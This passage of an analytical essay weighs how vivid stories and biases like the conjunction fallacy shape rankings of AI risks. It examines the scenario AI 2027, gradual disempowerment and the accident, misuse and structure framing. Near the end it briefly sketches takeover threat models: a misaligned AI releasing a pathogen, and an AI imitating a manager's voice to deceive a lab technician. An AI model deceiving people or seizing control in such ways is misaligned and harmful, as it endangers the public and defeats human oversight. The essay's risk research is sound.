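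This result could matter when people compare AI scenarios. A robot army is easy to imagine because films have already shown one. But someone asked to imagine citizens gradually losing influence over their government may picture nothing definite, and she may then judge it less likely than if nobody had asked her to imagine it.

When people struggle to recall examples of something, they can take the difficulty as evidence against it, even if they recall many. Dimara, Dragicevic and Bezerianos (2016), in *Accounting for Availability Biases in Information Visualization*, describe an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which people recalled either 6 or 12 occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled 12 had more evidence, but they found the task harder and rated themselves as less assertive. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) note that people may reach opposite conclusions depending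 on whether they rely on what they remember or on how easily they remember it. An expert who struggles to list twelve routes to an AI takeover might therefore think takeover less likely than one who easily lists three.

Imagining an action appears to make people only slightly more likely to take it. Ceylan, Diehl and Wood (2023), in *From Mentally Doing to Actually Doing*, found this small effect by combining 237 results from 40,705 respondents who had imagined doing something pleasant as consumers. The results don't measure judged probability, so they give only a rough idea of how strongly imagining affects people outside the classic experiments.

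### When a specific story seems more likely than a general one

A specific description can bring examples to mind that a general one doesn't. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median answer was 13.4. Other students were asked the same question about seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, and their median answer was 4.7, even though these include every seven-letter word ending in "ing".

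The Linda experiment produced a similar error. Participants read that Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of 142 students, 85% judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

Some participants might have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording for another group to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. When students chose a statement to bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% made the same mistake, as did 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

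Expertise in the subject did little to prevent errors in judging probability. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank, by probability, the symptoms that a patient with a given illness might have. On average, 91% ranked a rare symptom combined with a typical one above the rare symptom alone. Nearly all the physicians who answered a follow-up question said they had understood that a patient could have other symptoms.

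Tversky and Kahneman explained this result by arguing that people judge probability by representativeness, meaning how well a description matches their idea of the person or process behind it. Linda seems more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. The experiment is better evidence about narrative coherence than about vividness, because "active in the feminist movement" is not a very striking image. Similarly, a dry technical detail could make an AI scenario seem more probable if it fitted what readers already believed about AI.

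Researchers later repeated a version of the experiment in a preregistered study with 1,032 participants. They found the error again with Linda but not with a second character, James. The Linda result is therefore solid, but a detail that fits a character won't necessarily mislead people in every case.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes another Tversky and Kahneman experiment, one that more closely resembles AI forecasting. In July 1982 they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The typical estimate was about 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together.

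The two groups' answers can't both be right, but no analyst contradicted himself, because each saw only one statement. The mention of Poland may have helped analysts by reminding them of a plausible cause that the other group had overlooked. If so, the other group's estimate for the general statement was too low.

Describing the routes to an outcome can make it seem more likely, but in thirteen experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people lowered their estimate of an outcome's probability after learning the probability of each route to it. Each route is less likely than the outcome as a whole, and these smaller numbers seem to lower people's estimate of the total. A report that lists ten routes to an AI catastrophe at 1% each could therefore leave readers less worried than one that lists the same routes without numbers.

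### Vivid messages compared with plain ones

The most direct way to test vividness is to give people vivid and plain versions of the same message. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed such experiments in 1982 and found so little support for a general effect that they described it as "weak if existent at all". *Beyond the Obvious*, however, cites several experiments, including some from before the review, as showing that vivid information carries disproportionate weight in people's judgments. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, concluded that vividness often has no effect on attitudes, but when it does, it can make them either more or less favourable.

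Vividness may also seem more persuasive than it is. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which people rated a vivid message as more persuasive, although it didn't change attitudes any more than a plain one did. A critic who says a gripping AI story must be misleading the public could be overestimating its effect, and so could an author who chooses to write one.

Blondé and Girandola combined the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. The vivid versions used photographs, personal stories or concrete language, for example, while the plain ones used diagrams, statistics or abstract language. On average, vividness moved attitudes 0.31 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended, and intentions to act 0.39. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.31 means that a random person who saw the vivid version would have a more favourable attitude than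 a random person who saw the plain one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

That is more than Taylor and Thompson's review would suggest, but the averages are probably too high. They fell to 0.17 and 0.22 when Blondé and Girandola removed the most extreme results. The analysis also left out experiments that reported a non-significant result but gave too few figures to calculate the effect size. For experiments with several levels of vividness, the analysis compared only the lowest with the highest.

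Blondé and Girandola thought it unlikely that publication bias, journals' preference for positive results, had distorted the averages, because a statistical test for it was not significant. But the result was close to significant, and their graphs of the results were lopsided in the way publication bias would produce.

The experiments measured what people thought of a product, a policy or a way of behaving, and whether they intended to act. They did not directly measure judged probability. Someone might buy a smoke alarm after seeing a photograph of a burnt-out house without thinking a fire was any more likely. A vivid AI scenario could similarly make a reader care more about a risk, or want to work on it, without changing her estimate of its probability.

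### When vividness has an effect

The individual results that Blondé and Girandola collected ranged from an effect of 0.46 standard deviations opposite to the predicted direction to one of 2.22 in the predicted direction, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular text. Researchers have suggested several conditions that might explain the variation.

Smith and Shaffer argue in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* that vivid material helps a message when it fits the theme and can interfere when it doesn't. A report on AI-designed pathogens might hold readers' attention with a description of a failing laboratory lock but lose it with a description of the scientist's sports car. This is plausible, but Blondé and Girandola found no significant difference between experiments in which the vivid material matched the theme and those in which it didn't.

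They found more support for memory as the explanation, since vividness had larger effects in experiments where participants remembered more of the message. But only eight experiments had the data needed for this comparison, which concerned attitudes, and other evidence complicates it. In one experiment, photographs affected both memory and judgment, but the better memory didn't appear to cause the change in judgment. The dissertation *The role of imagery in memory for descriptions of behavioral episodes* reports another experiment, in which participants remembered more of the concrete information but were more influenced by the abstract information that told them what the concrete details meant.

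The effect of a vivid message also depends on what it makes people think of. The experiments in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* supported the view that vividness helps a message when the information that comes to mind favours it. In Blondé and Girandola's analysis, vividness changed attitudes more when people had more positive thoughts. A vivid account of an AI takeover could backfire if it mainly reminded readers of films they considered silly.

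Vividness also affected attitudes more when the topic was positive, such as an attractive product, than when it was negative, such as a disease. If AI catastrophes follow the pattern for other negative topics, the average across all the experiments overstates how much a vivid catastrophe scenario would affect attitudes. The difference for intentions was too uncertain to support the same conclusion.

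### Causes of death, dread and the wish for control

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes, then compared the estimates with official statistics. The researchers told some participants that car accidents killed about 50,000 people a year, to give them a sense of scale.

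Participants overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also tended to overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and murder, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as diabetes and strokes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about fifteen times as many.

This study is good evidence that the judgments of probability were wrong, but it can't isolate vividness as the reason. People often cite it as evidence that vividness distorts such judgments. Murders are easier to picture than deaths from diabetes, but they also get more news coverage and cause more fear. The experiment with famous names suggests that greater exposure and easier recall could produce much of the error without vivid images.

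Slovic also studied what makes people regard a hazard as risky, apart from how many people they think it kills. He and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and bicycles on several characteristics. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, and Slovic summarised them with two dimensions in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Dread risk is high when people see a hazard as frightening, uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears the danger. Unknown risk is high when they see its harms as new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood by science.

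The more dread a hazard caused, the riskier laypeople considered it and the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Experts' risk ratings matched the expected number of deaths per year much more closely. In one comparison of 30 hazards, students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

These results suggest that people would want tighter control over takeover by a single AI system than over gradual disempowerment, even if they thought the two equally likely. Takeover is sudden, uncontrollable and possibly fatal to everyone, so it should score high on dread. Disempowerment should score high on unknown risk because its harms are delayed and hard to observe, but it may cause less dread if daily life stays comfortable. This prediction is based on ratings of other hazards, and people could come to dread disempowerment if they saw it as irreversible.

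A strong wish to control dreaded hazards can be justified. People may reasonably object more to a danger that they can't avoid, or that could kill a million people at once, than to one with the same expected number of deaths. That preference belongs in a judgment of severity, but it is an error to raise an estimate of a scenario's probability because the scenario is frightening.

### Applying the results to unprecedented events

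In the experiments on letters and causes of death, researchers could check people's estimates against actual counts. No such counts exist for AI takeover or gradual disempowerment, so researchers can't measure how far an expert's probability is from the truth. But Tversky and Kahneman argued that psychologists could sometimes tell whether a judgment was likely to be too high or too low by studying how the person reached it.

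This works best when the influence has nothing to do with the probability. If an expert gives a higher estimate just after watching a film about rogue AI, and the film contained no information new to her, the increase is probably a mistake. It works less well for a carefully researched scenario, which may be vivid and also contain a good argument. Her earlier estimate may also have been too low. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study of flood-plain managers who treated recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so experts who rely on memory could underestimate every pathway. A vivid description of one pathway could then make its estimate more accurate while distorting its rank among the others.

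Logical consistency is easier to check, because the conjunction rule applies even when nobody knows the true figures. The physicians' results are a reason not to assume that AI experts will follow it. Graduate students with statistical training made the error less often, which suggests that knowing some statistics and seeing both statements together helps. A survey could therefore ask for the general and specific probabilities side by side.

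The sizes of the effects are much harder to apply. Most participants in Blondé and Girandola's analysis were students, and they were reacting to things like advertisements and health messages. An AI researcher who has thought about takeover for ten years may barely react to another story about it, or the first one she read may already have influenced her. Researchers could learn more by randomly giving experts either a vivid or a plain version of the same scenario, with the same claims and evidence. If the two groups gave clearly different probabilities, the wording would be responsible, although the experiment couldn't show which group was closer to the truth.

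## Detailed AI takeover stories and their effect on readers

Some critics suspect that AI takeover ranks high among possible catastrophes partly because it makes a good story. In an interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a specialist in the arts and humanities mentioned the "wonderful stories" in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who both write about superintelligence. The specialist said that such stories make the danger easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

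Critics can turn this remark into a debunking argument, which tries to weaken a belief by explaining why people hold it:

1. Takeover stories are more vivid than accounts of structural risks, in which the harm comes from changes across the economy, politics or culture.
2. People judge an event more likely after a vivid description of it.
3. Vivid stories have influenced the people who rank AI risks, and those people haven't corrected for it.
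4. Therefore they overrate takeover compared with structural risks.

The conclusion also assumes that people's estimates would have been about right without the stories. The argument weakens only beliefs that stories produced. It does not change how strong Carlsmith's six premises are, however a reader came across them.

This argument differs from the complaint that talk of takeover distracts from present harms, though people sometimes confuse the two. Someone could overestimate the chance of takeover and still worry as much as ever about biased hiring software, or estimate it correctly and ignore everything else.

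### Whether takeover stories are more vivid

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a story in dated instalments about OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems speed up the company's research. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* summarises it as a scenario in which superintelligence transforms the world within a few years and possibly causes human extinction by 2030. The table compares a takeover story of this kind with an account of gradual disempowerment.

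| | Takeover story | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | One AI system with a name and a maker | Thousands of firms, agencies and voters, with nobody in charge |
| Intention | The system pursues a goal that people oppose | Each participant wants something ordinary, such as lower costs |
| Moment of failure | People lose control at a particular time | There is no such moment, since people decide a little less each year |
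| Identifiable victims | Everyone | People who may be well off and may not notice a loss |

A takeover story has a clearer agent, intention and moment of failure. Its advantage is smaller when it comes to victims, because readers can't picture "everyone" the way they can picture one person.

Structural risks also have vivid present-day examples. A translator can lose her income to software, and a government can use face recognition to identify protesters. *AI 2027* includes structural harms too. In its scenario, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil in late 2026, and 10,000 people demonstrate against AI in Washington.

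Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that most people find AI takeover abstract because nobody has experienced anything like it. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, so a story about accelerating progress may feel unrealistic, and films have made the subject look like superhero fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after prominent public warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

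If superintelligence is hard to imagine, a takeover story could even make it seem less likely, just as students judged an illness less likely after trying to imagine its unfamiliar symptoms. But Trippenbach and colleagues rely mostly on general psychology for this argument, and they want campaigners to talk about everyday harms.

Vivid examples of structural risk are also limited, because they illustrate its early stages. Readers who can easily picture a translator losing work may still be unable to picture humanity permanently losing its influence. They could worry more about jobs without thinking disempowerment is any more likely.

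The human-like agent in takeover stories might make them vivid. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative minds feel real, but adds that researchers still need to test whether this affects which risks get attention. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the wording alone. Participants read seven or eight pages about AI in one of two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The human-like wording had little or no effect on participants' opinions, including on whether humans might lose control of AI. But the texts were neutral explanations, and human-like language could matter more in a story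 where the AI is a character.

AI takeover is easier to tell as a story, but it isn't more vivid in every respect, and much of its vividness depends on how the author tells it.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* built it

A team of five led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027*. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started over. They drew on trends in computing power and test scores, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how a situation might develop. In the first ending they finished, the race to build better AI continues. They then used roughly the same premises to write a more hopeful ending, in which developers slow down.

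The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it engaging, so the added vividness was deliberate. *AI 2027* credits him by saying that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". It was published with separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, AI goals and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander credits these forecasts with turning a "cool story" into a contribution backed by research.

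The authors chose concrete detail partly because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. Working out a whole future also made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. Specific predictions would also let people check later who had been right. Kokotajlo's less thorough 2021 scenario got many things wrong but correctly predicted American controls on exporting AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. He told Lawfare in a podcast interview that very few people were thinking about superintelligence through concrete stories.

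In AXRP podcast episode *50* (2026), which was about the scenario, co-author Eli Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He described a tradeoff between detail and plausibility, as the conjunction rule implies.

### What critics said about its precision and plausibility

*AI 2027* presents its authors' "best guess" and aims for predictive accuracy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander described it more cautiously as something like an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the authors thought events would probably move more slowly. By publication, Kokotajlo's median date for an explosion in AI capability had moved from 2027 to 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later still. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

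These descriptions are compatible. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% or less to each later year. Then 2027 is the most likely single year, but there is a 75% chance that the event comes later or never. A reader who sees only a story set in 2027 could easily miss this.

Some readers took *AI 2027* for a more confident claim than it was. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, groups it with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and describes both as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. *AI 2027* claimed less than that, since it offered two endings and was presented as one of many possible futures. El Louadi's main criticism doesn't depend on the misreading. He challenges every step the scenario relies on, namely that AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent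 and turns out to have lethal goals.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* calls the forecasts "way off" and predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself. Because these predictions can be checked against events, they are a more useful reply than a general complaint about science fiction. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommends reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction meant to win readers over to its authors' worldview.

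### How its predictions have done

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, compares the speed of real events in 2025 with the speed the scenario predicted. A score of 50% means that progress was half as fast as predicted. The predictions with numbers scored about 65% overall, while most of the others were on pace.

| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
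|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the authors chose to score their own predictions. They averaged across categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and they didn't want to give that subject so much weight. The average across individual predictions was 75%. Their result for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete varied even more, depending on the baseline. Progress was at 104% of the pace that their 2025 model implied for a world like the one in the story, but at 66% of the pace on the graph they had originally published, which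 contained an error.

At 65% of the original speed, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff. Their timelines had grown longer during 2025, but in August 2026 they reported in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that their timelines had since shortened slightly and that they were somewhat more confident in them.

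These results are a good reason to take the authors seriously about the pace of AI progress, but they are much weaker evidence about takeover. The scored predictions concern test results, money and computing power in 2025, whereas takeover depends on what goals later systems have and whether people can control them. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made a similar point, that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The authors also noted that one of their accurate predictions, about how developers train models to follow a written specification, was easy because it was already true when they published it.

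### Using a story as a consistency check

A detailed scenario can be useful even if its dates are wrong, because writing it tests whether a set of assumptions can all be true together. In the *AI 2027* story, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power by mid-2026, and its best company is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence agencies therefore plan to steal OpenBrain's model, which they might manage because OpenBrain's security can't keep out a determined government. The close race thus depends partly on weak security. A reader who thinks OpenBrain would have protected its model better has to give up the close race or find another reason for it.

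This kind of check can show that a story's combination of assumptions doesn't work or that it is possible, but not that it is likely. The two endings of *AI 2027*, for example, start from roughly the same premises, but only one involves an AI takeover, so those premises are compatible with takeover but don't make it inevitable.

It would also be valuable to test gradual disempowerment by writing a detailed story about it. The writer would have to decide, for instance, why voters in a particular country keep re-electing a government that no longer needs their taxes, or why that government keeps holding elections. Readers who find takeover easier to follow may do so partly because writers have put so much work into telling it.

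### What AI warnings do to readers' opinions

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate risks, such as biased decisions and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ between groups in subject but not style.

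The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by a modest 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants rated how likely AI was to cause the harm "or be capable of causing" it, so a higher rating could mean that someone thought AI was capable of destroying civilisation without expecting it to happen.

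Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether the existential headlines made people care less about immediate harms, and they found no consistent sign of this. In the first experiment, those headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, participants who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the third experiment. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

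It would therefore be hard to argue that the public overrates existential risk compared with bias or job losses. But those harms are already happening, so it would be strange if people thought extinction was more likely. The results don't show how people would compare takeover with gradual disempowerment, another catastrophe that hasn't happened.

They also don't show whether warnings about existential risk draw money or regulators' attention away from present harms, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* identifies as an open question. Critics who think the warnings do this must show that they caused the shift. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that the warnings increased hype and investment, and finds it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT increased investment, and that this investment then made people worry more about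 existential risk.

Longer warnings can change opinions more. In a separate part of the experiment by Hou and colleagues, 97 people's views changed substantially after they read extracts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. One of the articles compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who responded both times, the average estimated probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Those who had known little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered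 them.

This evidence is weak. The audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to report more concern. Soares gave the talk and also helped write the study. Even if the talk changed people's minds, its arguments may have been the reason. The articles Hou and colleagues used also contained claims and reasons as well as frightening comparisons. Neither study gave a second group the same content in plainer form, so neither can show that vividness raised anyone's estimate.

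If the difference between newcomers and experts holds in larger samples, a new takeover story would affect public opinion more than specialists' rankings. Specialists might still be overrating takeover, because older stories may already have influenced them.

### When a distant risk feels close

Writing a story about oneself is more vivid than reading a headline. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that asks a person about her life, invents the start of a scenario in which a policy risk affects her, and suggests phrases as she continues the story. They tested it with 1,007 participants on cuts to science funding and with 894 on attacks on satellites. In the science story, for example, the participant had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants.

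Some participants wrote these stories, some read someone else's story on the same subject, and some used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between writing a personal story and each alternative.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Risk feels close, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
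| Risk feels close, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they had a large effect on policy attitudes only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people's opinions about science funding were already more settled, partly because it had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites. If that explanation is right, a story about an unfamiliar pathway such as gradual disempowerment might change attitudes more than another story about rogue AI. This is a guess, because neither subject was an AI risk and the experiments didn't measure how likely people thought the risks were.

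Specific detail in a takeover story gives readers more to picture but also more to reject, as it did in the science stories. The 14-month wait was the second most common thing that participants praised about the science stories and also the second most common thing they criticised. One participant found the satellite scenario "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

Many participants who wrote about satellites said they had discovered how much of their daily life relied on them, from card payments to navigation. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the method could suit other things that people don't notice until they fail, such as democratic norms. It might suit gradual disempowerment for the same reason. A participant could write about appealing against a decision on her mother's care and finding that no human official has the authority to change it. However, some participants in the science experiment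 became so absorbed in their own difficulties that they lost sight of the policy, and the same could happen with a personal story about disempowerment.

### Tests that compare scenarios

The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues comes closest to comparing AI scenarios directly. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages and asked which was most compelling and which least. The 18 messages were of similar length and covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

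This contradicts the idea that existential danger automatically grips an audience. Telling a story didn't guarantee success either, since one of the least popular messages was a short story about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real. But the test measured which messages might move people to sign a petition or contact a politician. Someone can think takeover is quite likely and still be more willing to campaign about their job, especially if they think a petition might save it.

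No published experiment appears to have given people equally detailed stories of AI takeover and gradual disempowerment and then asked how likely each outcome was. Researchers could fill this gap by writing a vivid and a plain version of each story, then having each participant read one of the four texts and estimate the probability of both outcomes.

Suppose readers of the plain versions gave takeover and disempowerment a 10% chance each. If the vivid versions raised both figures to 15%, vividness would distort the ranking only when one pathway had better stories than the other. If the vivid versions raised takeover to 15% but left disempowerment at 10%, takeover would rank higher even when both stories were written with equal care, and the debunking argument would be much stronger. Researchers would need to test people who set priorities for AI safety as well as members of the public, since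 the argument is about those who rank the risks. They could base the takeover texts on *AI 2027*, if its authors still have the version that Alexander was given to make more fun.

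## Causal proximity, or how close AI stands to the harm

In a takeover, the AI system does the harm itself, while in gradual disempowerment the harm comes through millions of ordinary choices by people. This difference in causal proximity could affect a ranking even if readers found both scenarios equally vivid.

The three measures of causal proximity (steps, free human decisions and time) can rank scenarios differently. Trading software could crash a market in a few seconds through hundreds of automatic sales, with no human decisions. An AI adviser could persuade a president to start a war within the hour, which would involve far fewer steps but take longer and depend on a human decision.

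Steps, free human decisions and elapsed time are all hard to measure. "The AI system attacks the power grid" is one step, or forty if the writer describes every stolen password, so step counts are comparable only between scenarios written at the same level of detail. It can also be unclear whether a decision is free. A laboratory technician who mails a sample because an AI system imitated her manager's voice has made a decision, but she would not have made it had she known the truth. Elapsed time depends on which event is chosen as the start.

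Proximity is different from counterfactual dependence, which concerns whether the harm would have happened without AI. Suppose an AI system launches a missile that an officer was about to launch anyway. The system is the immediate cause of the deaths, but removing it would have saved nobody. Conversely, a war might start because AI had ruined an exporting country's economy ten years earlier. AI would be far from the fighting, but the war would not have happened without it.

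Moral and legal responsibility is a further question. A company may be partly to blame for deaths caused by criminals who used its model, even though the criminals' decisions came between the model and the deaths. Saeri and colleagues give the example of harm from several interacting AI systems. Whether the companies that supplied the computing power share responsibility depends on how much weight someone gives to near and distant causes. More data could help show whether AI makes a catastrophe more likely, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible.

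### Accident, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the common practice of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, for instance to fake someone's voice for a fraud. They argued that both categories focus on the last step before the harm and so leave out much of what led to it.

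"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes the situation and incentives people face. Its example was the European railways before the First World War, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped start and widen a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions.

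One way to distinguish the misuse, accident and structural perspectives is to ask whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. A less malicious user might prevent misuse, and a more careful engineer might prevent an accident. But when the causes are structural, changing one person's behaviour may barely reduce the risk, because others face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what triggered the avalanche.

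The same event can be explained both by a technical fault and by pressure on the people building the system. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned that feature off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure, which a better vision system would not have removed, to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

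Accident, misuse and structural risk are difficult to treat as separate categories. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that a category for risks where structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries, and that structural risks can overlap with accidents and misuse. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter suggested that unintended catastrophes caused by negligence would fall between accident and misuse, and might make up most of the risk.

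The labels can also imply a judgement about blame. Shah said in the same discussion that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. A company might therefore prefer to call a disaster structural even if its managers could have prevented it.

### Risks and risk factors

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguished existential risks from risk factors, which for him include anything that makes people less able to respond to a catastrophe. A common example is war between great powers, which could lead them to develop or use more dangerous weapons. *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry, also defines the opposite, a security factor, which makes an existential catastrophe less likely.

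Ord measured the importance of a factor by asking how much of the total risk would disappear without it. He put the existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and guessed that around a tenth of it would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight each other. By that estimate, great-power war accounts for about 1.7 percentage points of the risk (1/6 × 1/10), more than most of the individual risks in his book. Health researchers use the same approach for smoking, which isn't itself a disease, when they estimate how many deaths from cancer and heart disease there would be without it.

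*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* questions whether the distinction means much. If a war makes a pandemic more likely, then learning that there has been a pandemic also makes it more likely that there has been a war:

P(pandemic given war) > P(pandemic) exactly when P(war given pandemic) > P(war)

The probabilities alone therefore don't determine which event is the factor and which is the risk, and neither does the order of events. If a pandemic kills most people and a war then destroys what remains of civilisation, it would be odd to call the war "the risk" just because it came last.

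A reply on the same page is that whether something counts as a risk factor depends on what someone is trying to change. Someone working on biological security will treat great-power conflict as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan will treat bioterrorism that way. If this is right, calling something a risk factor describes its place in a particular analysis and is no reason to rank it lower.

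Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied the idea to AI systems that already existed or were under development. They argued that such systems could raise existential risk even if nobody built an AI with human-level general intelligence. They drew a diagram with arrows from the effects of these systems to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and misaligned AI. If recommendation algorithms spread false claims about vaccines, for example, people might respond badly to a pandemic more dangerous than COVID-19. A single cause could also contribute to several catastrophes, as rivalry between states over AI could both lead to nuclear war and push developers to neglect safety. They expected little effect on natural risks such as asteroids, except that AI might make governments worse at responding to threats in general.

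The diagram shows how AI could contribute to these catastrophes but not by how much, and a ranking needs an estimate of the size of each effect. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen presented it as a hypothesis and did not try to weigh AI's harmful effects against its benefits. One arrow runs from the energy used in training AI to climate change. They cite an estimate that training one language model emitted 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, equivalent to 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. That effect is real, but one model's emissions would hardly change the climate.

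### Three ways for AI to contribute to mass death

The table compares three scenarios using the measures above. It counts steps, decisions and time from the AI system's contribution onwards.

| | Misaligned AI system releases a pathogen | Person releases a pathogen with AI help | Leaders order a nuclear strike under time pressure created by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Few, as people usually tell it | More, including laboratory work | Many, through military planning and a crisis |
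| Free human decisions | None, unless people knowingly help | At least one, to release the pathogen | Several, by leaders and officers |
| Time | Perhaps weeks or months | Perhaps months or years | Years from the AI's deployment, minutes from the alarm |
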